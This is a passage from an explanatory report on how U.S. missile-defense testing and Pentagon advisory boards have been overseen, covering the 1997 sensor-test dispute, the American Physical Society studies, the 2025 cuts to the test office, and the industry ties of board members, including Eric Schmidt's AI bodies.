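In 2002 GAO found no fraud. It judged that the contractors' reports, taken together, had given project officials enough information to understand the test's main results and limits, but that undefined words such as "excellent" could be misunderstood. Sensor experts whom GAO hired at Utah State University found that the poor cooling had shortened the sensor's detection range by only about 7 percent, and that the power supply had caused most of the false alarms. GAO did not rerun the discrimination analysis, which tested whether the software could tell a warhead from decoys. Boeing had since chosen Raytheon's kill vehicle, and the software under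 investigation never guided an interceptor. The Pentagon and the contractors called the report irrelevant because of Boeing's choice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*.

### Postol's charges and the MIT inquiry

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and a critic of missile defense, studied the test after learning of Schwartz's suit. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House chief of staff that nothing in the sensor's signals could distinguish the warhead from the decoys, and that the missile defense office and its contractors had hidden this by tampering with the data. He also disputed the engineering team's finding that the Kalman filter could follow an oscillation in one object's signal, arguing that the data contained no such oscillation.

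The FBI examined the charges at the request of 53 members of Congress. It found no evidence that anyone had altered the data and called the rest of the charges a scientific dispute.

Postol had worked from a censored draft of the team's report. A Pentagon investigator had blacked out what seemed secret and given the draft to Schwartz, and a copy reached Postol. The missile defense office later decided that the investigator had lacked the authority to release it and had missed some classified passages, so the censored draft became secret too. By the time security officials asked MIT to retrieve it, it was already widely available on the web. GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) examined the Pentagon's decision to classify parts of Postol's letter as well, and found that officials had followed the rules.

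In 2001 Postol took his complaint to MIT, which runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon. *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006) describes the inquiry that followed. In March 2002 the provost asked Edward Crawley, an aeronautics professor with a security clearance, whether the complaint deserved a full investigation. Crawley concluded in his first draft that it did not. After Postol objected, Crawley changed the conclusion and listed six unanswered questions, including why the team had analyzed only part of the data and why its report omitted the sensor's faults.

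MIT planned to give the questions to outside experts with clearances. In May 2003 the Missile Defense Agency, as the missile defense office was by then called, refused them access to any classified documents. The agency argued that the FBI and GAO had already settled the matter. It also pointed out that the Pentagon had invoked the state secrets privilege in Schwartz's suit. The privilege lets the government withhold military secrets from a court, and the suit had failed earlier that year partly because the judge could not see the evidence. The agency also classified Crawley's report. The dispute between MIT and the Pentagon lasted 33 months.

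In 2006 the Pentagon agreed to investigate its own review and appointed Brendan Godfrey, who directed the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. At MIT's insistence it added an outside adviser, Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin and former MIT trustee. Augustine disclosed past ties to several of the organizations involved, and Pentagon lawyers cleared him. He said that almost anyone who understood such a narrow field, with only one customer, would have worked in it.

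Godfrey and Augustine interviewed 49 people and had access to the secret files. They cleared the two Lincoln Laboratory scientists on all six questions. Federal rules define misconduct as deliberate or reckless fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest error, so the verdict did not settle whether the scientists' review was sound. Godfrey thought the scientists should have discussed the sensor's faults but accepted their explanation that the ten or so intended readers of their report already knew about them. He called one of the team's favorable sentences "generous". He also found that official statements that the test had demonstrated discrimination were too broad and not fully supported by the data.

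Godfrey's review, which had access to the secret files, corrected one of Postol's errors. It found that the oscillation was present in the data, although it was hard to see in the graphs that Postol apparently had. Postol still said that the report "basically verifies every allegation I have made", according to *Lincoln Lab Not Guilty of Fraud, DoD Says* (2007) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. He had a point about the institutions' conflicts of interest, since the Pentagon had judged a review that its own office had ordered, and MIT earned money from running the laboratory. But he was wrong to think that public documents were enough to settle the case.

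Secrecy also hurt the accused, because two scientists named in newspapers could not answer the charges in public for almost six years. A co-author of GAO's reports on the test later accused GAO of suppressing evidence of misconduct and argued that Lincoln Laboratory had a conflict of interest, because TRW's software drew on ideas from the laboratory's research. Godfrey records both the accusation and GAO's strong denial.

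### The American Physical Society's studies

The American Physical Society, which had no contract with the missile defense office, published three major studies of whether missile defense weapons could work. Each study group handled secrecy and criticism differently.

Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Harvard physicist, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories chaired the American Physical Society's 1987 study of lasers and particle beams for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The Pentagon gave the group classified briefings, and in return the group submitted its text for a security review, which delayed publication for months. The group concluded that even in the best case, judging whether such weapons would be effective would take a decade or more of research. The program's managers called this too pessimistic. A month after the study appeared, the Heritage Foundation published *Scientists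 Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (Holmes 1987), which attacked the study's technical quality. The foundation had also published Warner's criticism of the Office of Technology Assessment three years earlier.

The society used no classified material in its second study, on boost-phase defense. According to *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), the society and three foundations, MacArthur, W. Alton Jones and Carnegie, paid for the work. The study group's twelve members came from universities, national laboratories, RAND and private consulting. A separate committee reviewed the report, which the society first released in July 2003.

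The group calculated that, after a launch had been detected and tracked, an interceptor would have less than 170 seconds to reach a liquid-fuel missile and less than 120 seconds to reach a faster solid-fuel one. The defense could fire only once. Interceptors based in space could in principle reach their targets, but because satellites keep moving around the Earth, the country would need a thousand or more to stop a single missile. The group concluded that none of the systems it studied could defend the whole country against solid-fuel missiles in the foreseeable future.

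Members of the study group had briefed the Missile Defense Agency privately in October 2002. When the report came out, the agency replied that it was still confident boost-phase technology had "great potential", according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003). The agency's reply did not address any of the study's calculations. The study's main weakness was its timing. It took two years, longer than the society had planned, and appeared after the year's budget was essentially settled. A consultant to Senate Democrats said their party would have held hearings on the study if it had come out before they lost the Senate in November 2002.

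The most useful criticism came from another physicist, Dean Wilkening, who thought that interceptors fired from aircraft had better prospects. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues*, traced part of the disagreement to Wilkening's reliance on an airborne radar that did not yet exist and that the study group thought would take more than ten years to field. Anyone could read both analyses and decide which assumption was more realistic, which was not possible with the 1998 review of TRW's software.

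The third study considered whether the United States could stop a single North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession. The society's Panel on Public Affairs commissioned it and published it in 2022. It found that existing defenses were inadequate and would probably remain so for 15 years. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency disputed this. That September the society admitted that errors in the report had understated the promise of a new plan for shooting down missiles (The New York Times' *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022)). The revised version came out only in February 2025.

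The report was independent but still contained errors that the society's own reviewers had missed. Outsiders found them because the calculations were public, and the society admitted them within eight months. The society then took more than two years to publish a corrected text, which is too slow to meet Congress's needs.

In *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, Lamb, Grego and colleagues (2025) kept the main conclusion. They wrote that the United States had spent about $400 billion on missile defense, mostly against long-range missiles, and that nobody had shown any resulting system to be effective against a realistic long-range missile threat. Nobody without access to classified information knows which decoys North Korea has, but they argued that the physics of decoys is well established and that effective ones are probably widely available.

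This panel may not have followed the advice that the society's officials gave GAO in 2002, to include both supporters and critics. One co-chair, Laura Grego, worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Philip Coyle was at an arms-control group, though he had run the Pentagon's operational testing from 1994 to 2001. Two members came from the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the chair, Frederick Lamb, had consulted for the Pentagon and IDA. The panel included nobody from the Missile Defense Agency or a company that builds interceptors. Such people would have had interests too, but they might have caught the errors sooner.

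For more than a decade, the government obtained candid reviews of missile defense and mostly carried on. In 1998 a panel led by General Larry Welch, which the missile defense office itself had commissioned, warned of a "rush to failure". Congress ordered a JASON study of discrimination (telling warheads from decoys) in 2010, and the Missile Defense Agency waited seven years to release an unclassified summary. In 2012 the National Academies, in a report Congress had also requested, called discrimination the most formidable challenge for this kind of defense.

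### The Pentagon's operational test office

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because the services were judging their own weapons. The director must be a civilian, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The President can dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense without going through the officials who buy weapons, and sends an annual report to the Secretary and Congress at the same time. The Secretary may add comments.

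The office's strongest power is over production. A major weapon cannot go beyond the small early batches known as low-rate production until it has undergone operational testing and the director has told Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress can still buy a weapon that fails, but it will have the director's official finding when it decides.

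The law also bars employees of the company that makes a major system from taking part in its operational test, unless the Pentagon plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. The company may not help set the criteria for judging the results. The director may not hire outside advisers who worked on the system's development, production or earlier testing without explaining in writing why they will be impartial. Such rules would have prevented Boeing from choosing which seconds of data counted, but they did not apply to the 1997 sensor flight, which was an early development experiment.

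Missile defense largely escaped the rule on production too. In August 2000, while Coyle was director, the office made 50 recommendations for testing the system against long-range missiles, including adding launch sites and interception areas so that the tests would stop repeating much the same flight. President George W. Bush decided to field the system by September 2004. GAO's 2004 report *Missile Defense* found that the Missile Defense Agency was acting on most of the recommendations but would not complete many of them by then. POGO's *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight* warned that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's memo restructuring the program threatened the test office's power and independence. The office could still report that the tests were limited, but it could not delay a system that the President had ordered into service before it was finished.

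In late May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, roughly half its previous size. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law did not require. The Pentagon expected the change to save more than $300 million a year.

Critics in Congress objected that so small a staff could not oversee the Pentagon's major programs, and some connected the cut with Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a much larger missile defense. Trump had announced on May 20 that officials had selected a design, and that the system would be working before the end of his term at a cost of $175 billion, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*. The test office had the only government testers with a legal right to report to Congress, and at full strength it would have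 been the official body most likely to tell Congress that Golden Dome was not ready. The cut came just as Golden Dome, the program that most needed those testers, was starting. The timing does not prove the motive, and Hegseth was cutting other Pentagon offices that spring.

The law gives the director a right to "sufficient" professional staff but sets no minimum, so a secretary can shrink the office without a change in the law. The cut also affected a new part of the office's work, the operational testing of weapons that use AI or act autonomously, on which the Pentagon had issued a manual in December 2024. Testing these systems takes more labor than testing a missile whose design stays fixed, because somebody has to decide after each software update whether the earlier results still hold.

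## The Defense Science Board and the Defense Policy Board: members with ties to contractors

In April 2025, a month before he halved the test office, Hegseth dismissed the members of the Pentagon's outside advisory boards. The best known were the Defense Science Board, which had advised on military technology since 1956, and the Defense Policy Board, which has advised on strategy since 1985. He has since merged the Science Board into a larger board and appointed new members to the Policy Board. Both before and after these changes, the boards have included people who work for defense companies or invest in them.

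### How the Pentagon fills a board

The 2026 charter and membership plan of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB), which replaced the Defense Science Board, describe how members are chosen. The under secretary for research and engineering, who runs much of the Pentagon's technology work, asks the board's staff and senior officials for names. The board's designated federal officer shortens the list, and the under secretary reviews it with the secretary's White House liaison. Lawyers check it against federal rules, and the secretary or deputy secretary makes the appointments. Terms last one to four years, but the Pentagon must renew each one annually, so it can drop a member by not renewing the appointment.

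Most members are special government employees, and they file confidential financial disclosures only after the secretary or deputy secretary has approved their appointments. An ethics official then decides whether a member must sell shares, step aside from a subject or seek a waiver. Outsiders usually learn of a conflict from a journalist or from the member's own résumé.

The plan rules out "representative" members, who are not subject to ethics review. This affects people like David Norquist, a former deputy defense secretary who now heads the National Defense Industrial Association, the defense companies' trade group (Science, Technology and Innovation Board, *David Norquist*, 2026). He officially serves to give his own judgment, so section 208 applies to him. Under that section, the association's interests count as his, but those of its member companies generally do not.

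The charter also forbids the board to advise on individual purchases, which keeps a member from helping the Pentagon choose between the member's own company and a rival. But the rule leaves the board mostly with broad questions, to which section 208 rarely applies, so ethics officials have few reasons to require members to recuse themselves.

### Task forces and the case for industry engineers

The old Defense Science Board had up to 40 members from government, the military, universities and industry. Task forces did most of its work. For each one, a senior official signed "terms of reference" that set the question, and board members and outside specialists took briefings for several months and drafted a report. The full board reviewed the report before it went to the Pentagon's leaders. Many of the reports, on subjects such as how to reform weapons testing, also went to Congress, according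 to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*.

The new board keeps much of this system. A task force may report only to the full board, and its members may not brief officials on their own. These limits stop a small group from passing private advice to the secretary in the board's name, and they can also exempt the task force's own meetings from the open-meeting rules.

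The argument for putting industry engineers on task forces is that they know things professors do not, such as why a factory cannot build a promising design at a reasonable price. JASON's 2017 report on AI, which drew mainly on academics, is a fair example of what a board can miss without them. The career of Dan Javorsek, a member of the new board, shows how hard it can be to separate expertise from commercial interest. According to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Dan Javorsek* (2026), he led Air Force operational testing of the F-22 and F-35 and ran research programs on AI that flies combat aircraft. Few people have done both. He is now chief strategy officer of Scientific Systems, which develops software for autonomous military systems.

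Excluding people from industry would not remove every tie either. The physicist Shirley Ann Jackson, a former university president who served on the old board, was also a company director, according to the Defense Science Board's *Shirley Ann Jackson* (2023).

One argument against appointing members with ties to contractors is that they learn what the Pentagon is worried about and what it may want to buy in five years. This is useful to an employer even if the member never recommends anything in the employer's favor. Federal ethics rules forbid members to use non-public information for private gain, but that is difficult to enforce when the information is only a better sense of what the Pentagon will spend money on.

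### Richard Perle and the 2003 policy board

Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under President Reagan, became the unpaid chairman of the Defense Policy Board in 2001. He was also a partner in Trireme Partners, a venture fund that sought to invest in security technology. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that Perle had lunched in France with two Saudi businessmen, and suggested that he did so partly to raise money for the fund. Perle denied doing anything improper.

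The second report concerned Global Crossing, a bankrupt telecommunications company that wanted to sell itself to Asian investors. The Pentagon had security objections to the sale, and *The New York Times* reported that the company had hired Perle to help win the government's approval. His fee was $725,000, of which $600,000 depended on that approval. He resigned as chairman on March 27 but stayed on the board until early 2004.

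The Pentagon's inspector general investigated at the request of Representative John Conyers and concluded that November that Perle had not broken the ethics laws. Those laws generally allow a special government employee who has worked no more than 60 days for a department in the past year to represent private clients before it, except in a specific matter that the employee has worked on as an official. Policy board members worked only a few days a year, and the board had no part in reviewing the Global Crossing sale. Perle could therefore lawfully advise the defense secretary while a company paid him to help overcome the department's resistance.

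The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, examined the whole board that year and found that nine of the 30 members had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts in 2001 and 2002, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry*. That total measures what the companies received and is little guide to what the members earned. A director of a very large contractor would account for much of it without having influenced any award.

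The affair led to a new chairman but little change in the board's rules. From 2010, the White House barred registered lobbyists from serving on advisory committees as individual experts, and the STIB's membership plan still follows the 2014 version of that guidance. The ban does not cover investors or most consultants, and it probably would not have kept Perle off the board.

### Replacing the members, 2020 to 2025

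In President Trump's last weeks in office in 2020, the Pentagon removed nine members of the Defense Business Board, which advises on management, and named eleven new ones. They included Corey Lewandowski and David Bossie, who had helped run Trump's 2016 campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House fires Defense Business Board members*. The acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller, said the appointees had "a proven record of achievement within their respective fields". The Pentagon also removed many of the Defense Policy Board's most influential members. Less than a month later it named eight new members, including the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, according to a news report carried by WWSG, a speakers' agency.

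In February 2021, President Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, responded to a rush of late appointments by telling several hundred members of the Pentagon's advisory boards to leave while officials reviewed whether each board was needed. His concern was reasonable, but the order also removed experts who had nothing to do with those appointments.

Hegseth did much the same in April 2025, after a 45-day review. In his memo, he asked for "fresh thinking to drive bold changes", according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026). The department's public statement also mentioned "new strategic direction" and the efficient use of resources (quoted in Druker, 2025, *Hegseth dismisses Pentagon advisory committees*). The Latin Times' *Hegseth Fires Pentagon Advisory Board Members* reported that dozens of members were dismissed, and that new administrations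 commonly review these boards, though not on this scale.

| When | Who ordered it | Reported scale | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Trump administration | Nine removed from the business board, many from the policy board | Some business board terms had expired |
| February 2021 | Lloyd Austin | Several hundred across the department | Review of every board after a rush of appointments |
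| April 2025 | Pete Hegseth | Dozens, including the science and policy boards | "Fresh thinking", new priorities, efficiency |

None of these orders needed approval from Congress, so members of a board that the secretary created can expect to lose their seats when the administration changes, and sometimes sooner. The Pentagon also went without the policy board's advice for the fourteen months between the removal of the old board and the appointment of the new one.

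### One board instead of two

On January 29, 2026, Hegseth merged the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board, which had brought technology and business leaders into the Pentagon since 2016. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) said in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) that the merger would end "indecisive overlapping groups". The department later said the new board would give "one voice for innovation" in place of competing recommendations.

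There was some overlap to remove. In the late 2010s, for example, both boards studied how the Pentagon buys software and reached broadly similar conclusions. But their members came from different backgrounds, and a secretary who receives conflicting reports at least learns that the experts disagree, whereas a single board may report only what its members agreed on.

Under the charter, which the Pentagon filed on February 25, the board may have up to 40 members and advises on science, technology, manufacturing and how the Pentagon buys things. It expects to meet about four times a year, at a cost of about $7.1 million.

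The board reports to the secretary or the deputy secretary through the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. It works only on tasks that one of those three officials assigns in writing. Michael's office also funds and staffs the board and helps pick its members. The old science board worked under the same office, but the office now has more work of its own to defend. Washington Technology reported in early 2026 that the Pentagon was aligning its main AI office and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, more closely under the under secretary.

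One of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's first two studies concerns this kind of arrangement. According to the board's *Current Efforts*, Congress required it in the fiscal 2026 defense act to find the best way to organize software delivery across the department, including by assessing the existing offices. The board may have to tell its sponsor that some of the sponsor's own offices belong elsewhere. It helps that Congress chose the question, because the board could not have chosen it itself.

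The other study, also requested by Congress, is about a missile test range on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The board must advise whether the range should join the test sites that the Pentagon maintains for all the services. The board scheduled a meeting on this in Huntsville, Alabama, for May 12 to 14 and closed all three days to the public. According to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the under secretary decided that classified material would come up throughout and could not usefully be separated from the rest.

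Some secrecy is easy to justify, since the range's capabilities bear on what the country knows about foreign missiles. But the study also covers who pays for the site's upkeep and the future of its partnership with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and it is hard to believe that all of that is secret. The agenda also put the deliberation and the vote on recommendations in closed session. Washington Technology pointed out that the old innovation board held public meetings while the old science board met in private. In this case the merged board followed the science board's practice.

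### Counting the new board's members

The Pentagon appointed 18 members in the first round and 15 in the second, for a total of 33 by May 2026. The board publishes their names and short biographies, so outsiders know much more about them than about the members of JASON.

This count covers 22 of the board's 33 members. It relies on the board's own biographies for 18 of them, and on a biography or announcement from the member, an employer or a university for the other four. It leaves out Albrecht, Anastasio, Betz, Bowman, Davis, Jette, Lehman, Lehrman, Robusto, Tousley and Trebes, so the totals are minimums for the whole board.

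Each member goes into one group, based on their main current position. A member also counts as an investor if the biography names a defense or AI company that the member founded and still runs, or that the member's current investment firm has backed. Past jobs and unnamed companies do not count.

| Main current position | Members | Number | Investors under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment firm | Hering, Jacobson, Maguire | 3 | Hering, Maguire |
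| Executive or employee of a technology, defense or engineering company | Butler, Javorsek, Miller, Mooney, Steinman, Wysocki | 6 | Butler, Miller |
| Consultant, company adviser or trade association head | Bierbauer, Geurts, Gfrerer, Norquist, Walker | 5 | None |
| University or research laboratory | Coleman, Droegemeier, Gosler, Nikolich, Oxford | 5 | None |
| Government | Galambos, Alicia Jackson | 2 | None |
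| Other business | Giuda | 1 | None |

Four of the 22 count as investors. John Hering co-founded Vy Capital, whose holdings include SpaceX, the AI company xAI and the AI chip maker Cerebras (Science, Technology and Innovation Board, *John Hering*, 2026). Shaun Maguire is a partner at Sequoia Capital and led its investments in SpaceX and xAI (Science, Technology and Innovation Board, *Shaun Maguire*). Gary Butler founded and runs Camgian, which sells AI for defense, according to Camgian (2026). Christopher Miller, the acting secretary who defended the 2020 appointments, recently started a counter-drone company and sits on the boards of several others (Science, Technology and Innovation Board, *Chris Miller*, 2026).

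Three other members nearly meet this strict rule. Alexander Jacobson is a partner at 137 Ventures, but the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Alexander Jacobson* does not list the fund's holdings, and his work on SpaceX was for an earlier employer. Bryant Wysocki runs a research company that the same board's *Bryant Wysocki* (2026) does not name. Joshua Steinman runs a startup that protects industrial control systems from hackers, according to *Steinman Bio*, which counts only if cybersecurity is considered defense. Including all three would bring the total to seven.

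Ties other than investments are more common. The first three groups in the table make up 14 of the 22, or at least 42 percent of the full board. They include Steven Walker, who was Lockheed Martin's chief technology officer until recently. He is now a consultant and a director of three research and technology organizations, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Steven Walker* (2026). Tom Mooney works full-time for the engineering contractor Parsons, mainly on projects for the Energy Department and NASA, according to George Washington University's *EEM Grad Tom Mooney Appointed*. These figures cannot show that the merger increased industry's share without a similar count of the old Defense Science Board.

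The biographies are also of limited use for finding conflicts. James Geurts, a former head of Navy acquisition, has served "several innovative national security firms", according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *James “Hondo” Geurts* (2026), which doesn't name them. One was Epirus, which makes defenses against drones. He joined its advisory board in 2021, according to Leishman's *Epirus Adds James Geurts, Joseph Reynes to Advisory Board* (2021), but that tie may have ended. The confidential disclosure forms would show which ties members still have, but only officials can read them.

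Some of the remaining members depend on the government instead. The chair, Milan Nikolich, and James Gosler both work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its research for the Pentagon. James Galambos is the chief architect of Golden Dome, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Jim Galambos* (2026). His board is studying the test range on Kwajalein, and a larger missile defense will probably need ranges like it. Only two of the 22 members, Victoria Coleman and Kelvin Droegemeier, are university professors, and Coleman previously ran DARPA and worked for Airbus.

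The Pentagon defends this mix as deliberate. When it announced the second round, it said that it had chosen members for their "disruptive mindset" and that "private-sector agility" would help the department get around bureaucratic obstacles. Those are sensible qualifications for studying how to buy software faster, but they would be poor ones for deciding whether a new system is safe to use, because one of the obstacles might be a test that the system has not passed.

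### The policy board named in June 2026

On June 29, 2026, Hegseth announced a new 15-member Defense Policy Board. Former trade negotiator Robert Lighthizer chairs the board, and former senator Norm Coleman is vice chair. The Department of War said the board's job is to give independent advice on strategy, including how the armed forces should modernize, but did not explain why it chose these members.

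Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, counted at least eight members with close ties to the defense industry or foreign governments:

- Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has backed the weapons makers Anduril, Saronic and Shield AI and the drone maker Skydio
- Theo Wold, senior counselor at Palantir, whose software the military uses to pick targets
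- Christopher Williams, whose consulting firm advises large defense contractors and who also sat on the 2003 board
- Blake Masters, who invests in technology startups and advises them
- Tom Feddo, founder of a national security consulting firm
- Michael Pillsbury, who had joined a defense and AI consulting firm a week earlier
- Mike Garcia, a former Raytheon executive and congressman
- Norm Coleman, a lobbyist for Saudi Arabia

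If only current ties to the defense or AI business count, the total falls from eight of 15 members to six, or 40 percent. Garcia no longer works at Raytheon, and Coleman's client is a government. Under the investor rule used for the merged board, only Andreessen clearly qualifies, since Responsible Statecraft does not name the startups that Masters invests in. Andreessen's firm also holds stakes in OpenAI and SpaceX, according to a report in The Hill quoted in *Trump Toady Pete Hegseth*, an opinion piece in The UnPopulist.

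The share of board members with industry ties has probably risen since 2003, but the rise is modest and smaller than critics have suggested. Raw Story's *'Here to raid the cupboards?'* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Guardian, quotes Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute as saying that about half the new board was "actively working in the defense industry", against a third under Bush. The institute's own list puts the share at 40 percent, and the Center for Public Integrity's count for 2003 comes to 30 percent. The two counts used different definitions, and each member of a 15-person board accounts for nearly seven percentage points.

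The size of members' financial stakes may matter more than the number of members who hold them. Andreessen's firm shares at least three defense investments with 1789 Capital, the investment fund of Donald Trump Jr. One is Anduril, whose federal funding rose from about $760 million to about $1.25 billion between comparable periods before and after Trump returned to office, according to Raw Story. Nothing links that increase to the board, which Hegseth appointed more than a year into the term. But a board that advises on modernization can recommend more autonomous weapons in general, and section 208 probably doesn't require Andreessen to step aside from a subject that broad.

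Scott Amey of the watchdog group POGO worried that members would "learn as much as they can" to help an employer or a client. The Pentagon did not respond to questions about the appointments.

Coleman's position comes under a different law, Section 219 of Title 18, which makes it a crime for a public official to act as a registered agent of a foreign government. The head of an agency can exempt a special government employee by certifying that the national interest requires the appointment, and a copy of the certificate goes into the agent's public file at the Justice Department. If Coleman still represents Saudi Arabia, Hegseth probably had to sign such a certificate. The law requires no such public record for a member who owns part of a weapons company.

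## Eric Schmidt's two boards: advice on military AI from technology executives

In 2016 Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, whose 1984 paper on missile defense had caused so much trouble for OTA, created the Defense Innovation Board because he worried that the Pentagon's computing had fallen behind Silicon Valley's. Fortune (2016) reported in March that Eric Schmidt would chair it. Schmidt had been Google's chief executive for a decade and was by then executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet.

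In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the country should develop AI for defense. Schmidt chaired it too. He held both posts from the commission's first meeting in March 2019 until his term on the innovation board ended, which ExecutiveGov reported in September 2020.

### Who sat on the two bodies

Carter and Schmidt chose the innovation board's other members together, according to the journalist Jonathan Guyer. Those members included Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, and Walter Isaacson, president of the Aspen Institute. In 2017 three members worked directly or indirectly for Google and two for United Technologies, a large defense contractor. Kurt DelBene, a Microsoft executive, joined later. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, came within hours of joining.

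Congress spread the power to appoint the commission's 15 members much more widely. The secretaries of defense and commerce chose some of them, and the senior Republican and Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose the rest. Members served for the life of the commission, so a new defense secretary could not remove them the way Austin and Hegseth later removed the members of the Pentagon's own boards.

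Even so, four of the 15 were senior people at companies that sell computing to the government, according to the list that EPIC, a privacy group, published:

- Andrew Moore, head of Google's cloud AI business
- Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon Web Services
- Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft's research laboratories
- Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle

Two others invested in technology companies: Chris Darby of In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the CIA, and Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist. The rest came mainly from universities, research laboratories and past government service. The vice chair, Robert Work, was a former deputy defense secretary.

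Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were fighting over a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in the commission's first year, and Oracle had sued over its exclusion. Rivals like these have good reason to object to a recommendation that favors a competitor, but no reason to object to a recommendation that the government buy more AI, because all of them would gain from it.

The ethics rules did not address that shared interest. The Pentagon treats its advisory board members as special government employees, and they sign a statement disqualifying themselves from particular matters that affect their disclosed interests. The commission's members were federal employees by statute and also filed disclosures. Work told Guyer that members watched for conflicts together and kept their discussions away from "particular commercial interests". Section 208 requires roughly that, and it usually leaves an executive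 free to vote for billions more in AI spending that would benefit the executive's company.

### Roma Laster's complaint

Roma Laster, a former Marine, was the innovation board's designated federal officer, and her job included making sure members followed the ethics rules. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), an investigation by ProPublica and *Fortune*, made her dispute with Schmidt public.

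Schmidt and other board members began touring military bases in 2016. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, he watched live video of a drone destroying a truck and saw dozens of people monitoring similar feeds by eye. One visitor remarked that software could do most of this work better. A little more than a year later, Google won a $17 million subcontract on Project Maven, which used image recognition to find targets in drone video. No published evidence shows that the visit led to the subcontract. A person close to the board told reporters that Schmidt had not known of Google's part in Maven, and Guyer reports that Schmidt said he played no role in winning the subcontract.

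The argument with Laster was about access. Three people told the reporters that after James Mattis became defense secretary in 2017, Schmidt asked to travel without approval for each stop. Mattis let board members go anywhere and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programs. The Pentagon denied that Mattis had extended Schmidt's privileges, calling them "no more and no less" than under Carter. Mattis's former press secretary said that all members had full access and that Mattis had insisted on it. So both sides agree that the chairman of a company selling to the Pentagon had very wide access to it, but they disagree about when this began.

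At one briefing Schmidt asked which company provided the cloud computing for a data project. When told it was Amazon, he asked whether the staff had considered others. Laster recorded this in a memo as a "point of concern". Any good adviser might have asked the same thing, but so might someone trying to sell Google's cloud services.

Laster asked for clarification of Mattis's order because she feared it would give some vendors an unfair advantage. According to the grievance she later filed, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis, and her superiors told her never to speak to him again. Her boss allegedly explained that "Mr. Schmidt was a billionaire and would never accept pushback, warnings or limits."

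In August 2017 Laster warned Mattis's chief of staff that the secretary was about to swear in Bezos at Amazon's headquarters, although Bezos had never completed the background check for a security clearance. The Pentagon cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Mattis met Bezos that day anyway, and Amazon executives used the visit to promote their cloud service. Amazon said officials had told it that Bezos did not need a clearance.

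The Pentagon removed Laster from the board in November 2017 and denied her grievance, though she kept a job in the department. A former official said she lost the post "because she insisted on them following the rules". A supporter of the technology companies saw the quarrel as bureaucrats using rules to slow progress. Schmidt declined to be interviewed, so the most damaging details, his threat and her boss's remark, come only from her side. The warnings, the removal and the denied grievance are better established.

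FACA lets an officer like Laster adjourn a meeting but gives her no special protection against reassignment. It was also of little use against the practice that worried her, because members learned most about the Pentagon's needs on private visits, which were not committee meetings. The board did hold regular public sessions, and the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) record the fourteenth, in Austin. The conflict rules that began with the Pentagon's 1963 directive apply to contractors, but Schmidt held his seat by appointment, so any benefit to Google came without a contract to which those rules could apply.

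### EPIC takes the commission to court

The AI commission at first held all its sessions in private, including five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020 and more than 100 briefings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for records and for access to meetings, got neither, and sued the commission, Schmidt and the Pentagon on September 27, 2019.

Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order an immediate release of documents, but on December 3 he ruled that the commission was an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act and had to answer requests for its records. The government then used the ruling to argue that the commission did not have to open its meetings, because an agency cannot also be an advisory committee.

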